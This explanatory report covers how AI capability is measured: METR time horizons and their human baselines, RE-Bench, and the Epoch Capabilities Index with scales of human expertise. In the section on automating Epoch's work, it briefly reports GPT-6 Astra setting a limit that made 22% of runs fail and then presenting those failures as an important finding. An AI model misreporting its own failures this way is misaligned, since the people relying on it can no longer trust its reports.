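The estimate of 10^15 operations a second is for running a brain, whereas effective compute refers to training. Thirty years at that rate come to about 10^24 operations, less than the 10^26 that serves as an upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. This does not show whether those models are more or less capable than a 30-year-old, because the two learn by different methods from different experience, and the brain's total leaves out the evolution that shaped its initial structure.

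Chess shows that raw computing power is a poor guide to performance. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain would perform about 2 × 10^17 operations in three minutes. The 1995 Pentium would have needed 11 seconds and roughly a billion instructions to choose a move at about Carlsen's level. The brain uses something like a hundred million times as much computing for the same standard of play because it is not built for chess.

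### An exchange rate that keeps moving

The gain from a doubling of computing power depends on the activity, on the kind of compute and on how strong the program already is:

| Program | What doubles | Elo points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, above 1 million positions a move | Search | 24 |
| Stockfish 3, first three doublings | Search | 63 |
| Hex programs | Training | 150 |
| AlphaGo Zero, from no search to five seconds | Search | About 150 |
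| Stockfish 8, below 70,000 positions a move | Search | 225 |
| AlphaGo Zero, hours 15 to 40 of one run | Training | About 1,100 |

More computing power can even make a system perform worse. The chess bots that give piece odds played worse against people when they searched further, until a new search method fixed most of the problem.

In language models, how much compute a better method saves depends on the size of the training run. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at about 10^15 operations and 28 at about 10^17, with an extrapolated factor of 91 at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. Any of the three factors could count as the effective compute that the Transformer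 added. Davidson's invented example has the same ambiguity, because its 2026 methods save a factor of 3.3 at the scale of 2026 but only 2.5 at the scale of 2025.

Computing power used to train a system for one activity may also fail to improve it at a closely related one. None of the programs that were already beating professionals could solve a Go problem from a Japanese collection of 1713 that is often called the hardest ever composed. These included the version of KataGo that had needed a fiftieth of Facebook's computing power. People had found many of the key moves by studying the problem for years. KataGo learned to handle it, and suggested three new moves, only after another week of training on the same 28 processors, with about 70% of its games starting from positions in the problem.

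## Task-time horizons

Elo ratings and handicaps, such as slowing a program until it plays level with a person, require an opponent, and most professional work has none. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on such work by the time horizon, usually the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. Length means how long the task takes a person, and the system may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

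### From a stopwatch to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of a list of four files takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Software scores every answer.

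METR hired professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose four people try one task. Three finish, after 20, 40 and 80 minutes, and the fourth gives up after two hours. The geometric mean leaves out the failed attempt and is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80, which is 40 minutes. The ordinary average of the same three times would be about 47 minutes, because the slowest person pulls it up more.

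The AI system then tries every task several times, six in METR's current procedure, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ability-minus-difficulty formula again, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. Because of the logarithms, going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one day to two.

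As an example, take an invented system that tries ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 56 | 93% |
| 15 minutes | 48 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 30 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 7% |

Each fourfold increase in task length divides the odds of success by about four, so the fitted odds are close to 60 minutes divided by the task's length. The fitted curve gives a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It would cross 99% at about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

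Kwa and colleagues found a similar spread in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks even when it averages 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than the average suggests, since GPT-5 would have finished only about two thirds of those tasks however many times it tried.

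### The people who set the clock

The people METR times have about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They are good professionals, but METR did not select them as the world's best programmers. They start without background knowledge of the project, as a freelancer or new employee would.

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors unfamiliar with METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long to make real repairs to it as the people who maintained it. AI systems did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that METR rates at ten hours might therefore take someone who knows the code between 33 minutes and two hours.

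A long horizon is therefore not evidence that a system beats the top human. Chess ratings put engines and champions on the same ability scale, but METR's method rates only the AI systems and uses people just to measure the difficulty of the tasks. To put the top human on the same scale, someone would have to give the best programmers the same tasks and record how often they succeed within a fixed time. Human failures can't be ignored. The contractors succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks in the first suite, so a system that succeeds half the time isn't obviously less reliable than they were.

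The horizon also doesn't measure how fast the AI works. METR notes that AI agents (systems that use tools and act in many steps) are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. Two systems could have the same horizon even if one took 20 minutes and the other three days to finish tasks that take a good programmer eight hours.

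### A race with equal time

An earlier METR project, RE-Bench, put people and AI agents under the same time limits. In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues wrote seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, and 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Each attempt earned a score that rose with the quality of the result, rather than a pass or fail. The researchers then compared scores at equal total time, which either side could spend on one attempt or divide among several, with only the best score counting.

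| Total time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents produced working improvements quickly but gained less than people did from extra hours, so they were the better choice for a two-hour deadline but not for a four-day one. These were 2024 agents, and today's would very probably keep their lead for much longer than two hours. But any claim that AI is better than experts at research should still include a time limit.

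The horizon measure leaves out this information. When METR added the seven problems to its suite, it rated each at eight hours and counted a run as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent gets the same credit whether it reaches that score in half an hour or takes all day, and it gets no extra credit for far exceeding every human score.

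METR has since compared two AI models by how much they help people in a fixed amount of time. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to speed up a training script and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This comparison measures the difference between the models in hours of human work, but for only one task.

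### Measurements from 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 the best model, o3, was at nearly two hours, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months in between. In early 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of its suite, with 228 tasks, and measured many of the models again:

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | 95% interval on version 1.1 |
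|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The other rows predate a small statistical correction METR made in March 2026.

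The intervals get wider because the suite has too few hard tasks. METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra counted 19 tasks rated above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of those at least once. Because it left so few tasks unsolved, horizons of 6 and 60 hours fitted the results almost equally well. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable on this suite.

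*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's results from version 2, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

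METR has published several doubling times, and a modest change in the figure makes a large difference over a year:

| Period and suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, first suite | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, first suite | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

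Version 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, so part of the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks METR includes. The newest estimate of the doubling time is shorter than the long-run one, but longer than the 89 days METR had found for 2024 and 2025.

Forecasts have mostly been too low. Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to pass one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If it doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach 167 hours in the summer of 2027. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, so the 40 hours reached in November falls between her two forecasts.

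### How much depends on the human times

The human times are the weakest part of the data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in those times. If METR's times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than it looks from the times of the few who finish.

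The doubling time is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes all the tasks look too short changes every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that affects only the long tasks would change the doubling time more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and real growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

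Equal steps in the logarithm of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the relation between human time and difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, instead of assuming a straight line. The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's line did.

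This affects how to read past horizons more than current ones. Models crossed the flat stretch in about 2023 and 2024, when a small gain in ability could multiply the horizon several times. Outside that stretch, the relation between time and difficulty is close to a straight line, at least up to the longest tasks in version 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian also find exponential growth in their own estimates. They recommend publishing a chart of time against difficulty with every set of horizons, especially as test suites add longer tasks.

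The horizon can still roughly indicate how wide the human range is. If one professional's time on a task typically differs from another's by a factor of about 2.3, the leading AI models' horizon grows by that factor in a little over four months at the current pace. Growing by a factor of 5 to 18, the gap between a contractor and a maintainer, takes 8 to 15 months. However, these factors reflect differences in speed and background knowledge, and don't include the difference between a competent programmer and one who can solve problems that the other never could.

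### Tests of judgment

All the horizons above come from tasks with answers that software can check. METR's November update also included work that software can't check. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

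The likely reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded thousands of times an hour. Nobody can check the choice of a research direction that quickly, because the result may take a year to arrive. This explanation fits Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics.

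METR's staff would use a new evaluation themselves, so their opinion is a good test of whether a design is useful to them. But they are also specialists judging work in their own field, and a competent outsider might have failed too. The philosophy test is better evidence that people are ahead, because it includes a direct human comparison. Neither result can be placed on the time scale, because the curve is fitted to successes and failures, which a task without a pass mark can't supply.

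### Do long horizons carry over to real work?

When the best models had a time horizon of around an hour, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that they could not reliably do even the work of a remote assistant. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Models improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it. METR later found that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

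Companies have begun to publish horizons for their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the internal 80% horizons of OpenAI and Google with what METR's scale would predict. Using scores on other tests, Naam predicts an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he uses predictions for the companies' own models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

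Naam lists three replies to his argument, one of which is that the index behind his predictions may be a poor guide to horizons. METR's newer measurements suggest that this matters little. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as for earlier models, then its 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours. That is still 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

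Anthropic has published much less of this kind of data and could be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but such a lead would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse inside the companies than on METR's scale.

The last and strongest reply is that real requests include some that nobody could fulfil, because the idea doesn't work or the data don't exist. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a system must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If its 80% horizon on possible tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon on all requests is shorter by another factor of five. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, the system has no 80% horizon, because it can't reach 80% at any task length.

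Much of the remaining gap could come from whose working time is counted. If the companies count the time their own experienced staff would need, their figures should be 5 to 18 times shorter than METR's for the same work, judging by METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors. Combined with the fivefold effect of impossible requests, this would explain most or all of a ratio of 33. Both kinds of horizon could then be accurate, because they measure different things.

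These explanations account less well for Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. A fixed share of impossible requests, or a different clock, lowers every horizon by the same factor without changing the growth rate. As the models improved, staff may have given them harder work, which would hold down the success rate at every task length. Skill at checkable tasks may also be carrying over less and less to other work.

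Some evidence suggests that AI is already useful in real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even a model with a 12-minute horizon can speed up research a good deal if people give it hundreds of short jobs a day and check the results.

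Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

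A score of 65% is still a fail, since Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if a person had handed it in. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. None met the employee standard. The average understates progress somewhat, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch removes tasks as soon as AI can do them, the score will stay below 100% however much of Epoch's work AI takes over.

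How well a time horizon applies to other work depends mostly on how precisely someone can specify that work. Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She put the horizon for such fully specified software at over 100 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the same models on METR's suite.

### Tasks that no person can finish

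METR averages the times of people who complete a task, so if everyone fails, it has to use an estimate instead. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, experts estimated the times for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, mostly because too few people had succeeded or nobody had made a valid attempt. An expert can make a reasonable guess at how long a large programming job would take, but has no basis for guessing the time needed for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

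Leaving out tasks that no person has completed would cap the scale at what people can do. Treating the human time for these tasks as infinite would be worse, because the formula gives any system with a finite horizon zero chance of success on an infinitely long task. A single success would therefore make the system's horizon infinite. AI systems have already completed such tasks in mathematics by proving results that no person had reached.

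The scale becomes hard to interpret even before that point. Cotra argues that very few tasks inherently take a year, in the way that fixing one bug inherently takes an hour. Most large software projects are collections of shorter tasks that a team can share. If nearly all of them are, a system that can reliably do two weeks of work could make progress on a project of any size, and its horizon would jump from weeks to decades without much change in ability. She doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need.

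One person's working life is about 80,000 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would pass that length in early 2030, and would then refer to tasks too long for any one person to finish. Benchmarks like RE-Bench avoid this limit by scoring work on open-ended problems. A result better than any person's still gets a score, which researchers can compare with what the best people achieved in the same time.

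## Test-based scales that include human groups

METR uses people to time its tasks but doesn't rate them, so its scale doesn't show where an average adult or an expert would fall. Tests that both people and AI models take could show this, but few test-takers have taken the same tests. Old models were never run on the newest benchmarks, developers seldom run new models on old ones, and for most groups of people, published scores exist on only a handful of benchmarks.

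Item response theory can handle such gaps. Psychologists developed it to compare students who took exams of unequal difficulty. It estimates every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together on one scale, using only the test results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the framework of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and treats each benchmark as one large question with partial credit:

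expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

This is the ability-minus-difficulty formula with an added slope, α, for each benchmark. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5's capability is 150, which is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.97), or 72%. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, which gives 59%.

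The same calculation works for any model on the index. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Capability | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
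| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 84% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 very well but barely separates the two newest models, because both score near the maximum. WeirdML separates models of similar capability less sharply but works over a wider range of capability. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

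### How overlapping tests link models that never met

Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, the third model's capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 40 points more difficult than the easy one, and the new model is 40 points more capable than the old one, even though those two models take none of the same tests.

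Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer, because these link the benchmarks poorly. A single model can still connect very different tests. In data from Epoch AI, for example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, so its capability of 142 should lie between the difficulties of the two tests.

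The scores determine only relative positions. The zero is arbitrary, as on any scale built from ability minus difficulty. The size of the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. Fixing the scale therefore requires choosing two numbers, as Anders Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, on a scale with no maximum.

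Epoch AI now estimates a range of plausible scores for each model instead of a single best one, a change described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). For example, it has listed Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. An interval that wide would easily cover the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which has 164.

### Human groups as test-takers

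The formula can in principle be applied to people as well as machines. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) took published human scores on the same benchmarks and treated each group of people as another model. The results use the older unit, in which GPT-5 scores 2.81 after the lab's changes to the data. The last column shows the date when a straight line through the leading models' scores reaches each group's score.

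| Human tier | Who is in it | Capability | Leading models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers, non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Experts' pooled answers | 2.97 | – |
| Top performer | Elite individuals | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

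GPT-5, the strongest model in that data, was 57% of the way from the average human to the top performer. On the lab's trend line, AI takes just under five years to go from average to top performer, compared with about 49 years in chess.

These figures cover only technical and scientific tests, and the lab points out that such tests leave out the ambiguity, social context and long iterative work of real jobs. One reader objected that the names of the tiers are misleading, because average people, generalists and experts all remain employable. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and had done worse than the leading models. Both are right if "domain expert level" means only an expert's accuracy on closed questions.

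The forecast date for top performers has much weaker support than the other dates. The 4.53 is based on two scores of 90%. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad earned one on the hardest level of a mathematics test, and the top player on GeoBench, an image-based geography test, earned the other. The lab gives a range of May 2027 to March 2028 for the crossing, but this doesn't account for any error in the 4.53.

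### Why easy tests put average people above experts

The lab's ranking of human groups looked sensible only after it removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

Most of the removed tests are easy for people and were hard for AI. Nearly all the test-takers in the data are AI models, so a benchmark that models fail gets a high difficulty rating, even if people find it easy. Anyone who does well on it gets a high capability score. On ARC-AGI, crowd workers scored 77%. With Epoch's difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21, that score alone would put the average human at 151, just above GPT-5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, crowd workers scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

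Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, while the experts had mostly taken science exams on which even they lost marks. The lab checked this explanation by filling in some of the missing scores, assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then ranked above the average human. The average human still ranked too high, probably because nobody had tested average people on the hard exams.

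More data would put the human groups in the right order, but it could not make one scale fit both people and models. Someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about which object will fall first, but many AI models could solve the chemistry problem and still get the common-sense question wrong. If the chemistry problem is easier for models and the common-sense question is easier for people, no single pair of difficulty ratings is correct for both groups. Psychologists say such a scale lacks measurement invariance.

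### Four axes instead of one

In September 2026 the Policy Lab published a version that gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, instead of one capability. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on each ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))

Here d is the difficulty and g is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 on a four-option exam. Because the formula adds the weighted abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge.

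The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on one ability and little else. Positions are for late August 2026:

| Axis | Defining benchmarks | Best models against people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual puzzles) | Above average humans, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA (science exams), FrontierMath | Above every tier |
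| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long tasks) | Just reaching skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old quizzes | Below people, but no current model has taken them |

The lab expected the best models to match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. On the agentic axis, it expected them to pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. Fable 5.2 came out after the study, so the human lead in fluid intelligence may already be smaller than the table shows.

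Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, very different sets of axes explained the results equally well, so the lab had to add two assumptions. The first is a fixed order among human groups. On every axis, domain experts must rank level with or above skilled generalists, and no committee may rank below one of its own members. This order doesn't set the size of the gaps or rank top performers against expert committees. The second assumption weakly favours improvement within a family of models, such as successive versions of Claude Opus, with a larger expected gain when more time passes between versions.

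To test the fit, the lab hid individual scores and predicted them from the rest. On a logarithmic measure of accuracy, the four-axis version beat the single axis by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. Dropping both assumptions reduced that lead by only about 107, so most of the gain came from the extra axes. Adding only the assumed order among people did not improve the predictions, so the scores provide no evidence for that order, though it is a reasonable belief about experts.

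Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs of the calculation place the human tiers differently but fit the scores just as well. In those four runs, the tiers are much lower on the agentic axis, so AI would soon pass all of them, and higher in fluid intelligence, where the best models are still below the average human.

The agentic axis is the least certain because it has hardly any human data. The lab's list of human scores contains none for the three benchmarks that define the axis. One of the few relevant entries is for OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, on which people who did not know the software scored 72%. The estimate that AI reached the level of skilled generalists in August 2026 therefore depends heavily on the assumed order and on a few loosely related tests.

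### What the science axis rewards

Models are furthest ahead on the science axis, but the lab doubts this lead has much to do with doing science. On the WMDP chemistry exam, specialists with PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. In biology, the specialists scored 61% and the best model 88%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the scores were 81% and 95%.

A chemist knows one part of chemistry in depth and has forgotten much of the rest, while a language model has read about all of it. An exam that covers a whole field therefore rewards breadth of recall. The lab's best evidence for this is that every model since 2023 scores above the human tiers on this axis, though few people would say that the 2023 models were better scientists than PhDs. The models' lead is real and useful to anyone who needs facts from many specialities at once, but it should not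 be treated as a lead in research.

### How good the human scores are

Wei and colleagues (2025), whom the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites, found that human baselines in AI evaluation are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons, and proposed a checklist for better ones. Some of the scores in the lab's first study illustrate the problem:

| Test | Tier | Score | Where the score comes from |
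|---|---|---|---|
| VPCT | Average human | 100% | Three volunteers |
| MATH, hardest level | Skilled generalist | 40% | One computer science PhD student |
| MATH, hardest level | Top performer | 90% | One Olympiad gold medallist |
| MMLU | Domain expert | 90% | An estimate by the test's authors |
| FrontierMath | Expert committee | 35% | Problems solved by any of several teams, 40 people in all |
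| PRBench Finance | Expert committee | 80% | How often experts agreed with one another |

Committee scores measure different things. Some are majority votes, the FrontierMath score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, and the finance score measures agreement, not correctness. Scores also vary between sources for the same group on the same test. Domain experts score 81% on GPQA Diamond in one source and 70% in another, where OpenAI had recruited them.

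The tiers aren't stable either. In the September version, the lab moved the gold medallist's score of 90% from top performer to domain expert, and the MMLU estimate from domain expert to the top level of high-school students. Both choices are defensible, since the MMLU figure came from the 95th percentile of student results. But if the same score can belong to either tier, the distance between the tiers isn't well measured.

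Models and people also differ in how they prepare. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, making them look more capable than they are. The crowd workers probably had no comparable practice. But some people worked under tight time limits or without tools, and would have done better with more time and reference materials.

The lab asks for experts to take easy and medium tests, and for average people to take hard ones. That would cost little compared with training a model, and would improve the scale more than another statistical refinement. Measuring the top human is harder, because a test on which the best people score 90% leaves little room to show how much better they are than the rest.

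### BRIDGE: test difficulty in hours of human work

Another way to relate the scale to human performance is to measure how long people take, instead of how many questions they get right. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to individual tasks, using only each AI model's successes and failures. They then compared the estimated difficulties with the human working times METR had collected for its 170 tasks.

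Difficulty closely matched human time, with a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time accounting for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a half-hour one should take a person nearly six hours. Liu and colleagues can use this line to estimate the human time for a task that nobody has timed, provided that enough AI models have tried it.

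They checked the estimates on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions whose organisers had recorded how long the first solution took. For 92% of the tasks, the estimate was between half and twice the real time. Two language models that guessed times from the task descriptions alone usually guessed too high. The check leaves out challenges that no model solved, since their difficulty could be anything above a certain point. Also, the first solution in a competition comes from the fastest people present, while METR timed ordinary professionals.

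BRIDGE estimates that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every six months. Liu and colleagues regard this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because BRIDGE uses METR's own tasks and times to convert difficulty into hours. BRIDGE also gives a shorter task length for its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, at about two hours, while METR measured roughly five.

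Like METR's method, BRIDGE uses people only to provide the task times, so it can't show how far a model is above or below an expert. It can make a time scale much cheaper to extend, but only until the tasks become so hard that every model fails them.

### One dimension or several among models

A single number works much better for AI models alone than for people and models together. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual results.

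The remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and often worse on GeoBench. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A related analysis at Epoch found that two factors explain most of the variation between models, one for general capability and one that its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

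Such differences can reverse a ranking at the top. Lee compares GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on indexes for single subjects, which Epoch puts on the same scale as the general one:

| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads by two points overall but trails by three in software, so which model is "more capable" depends on how many software tests the index includes.

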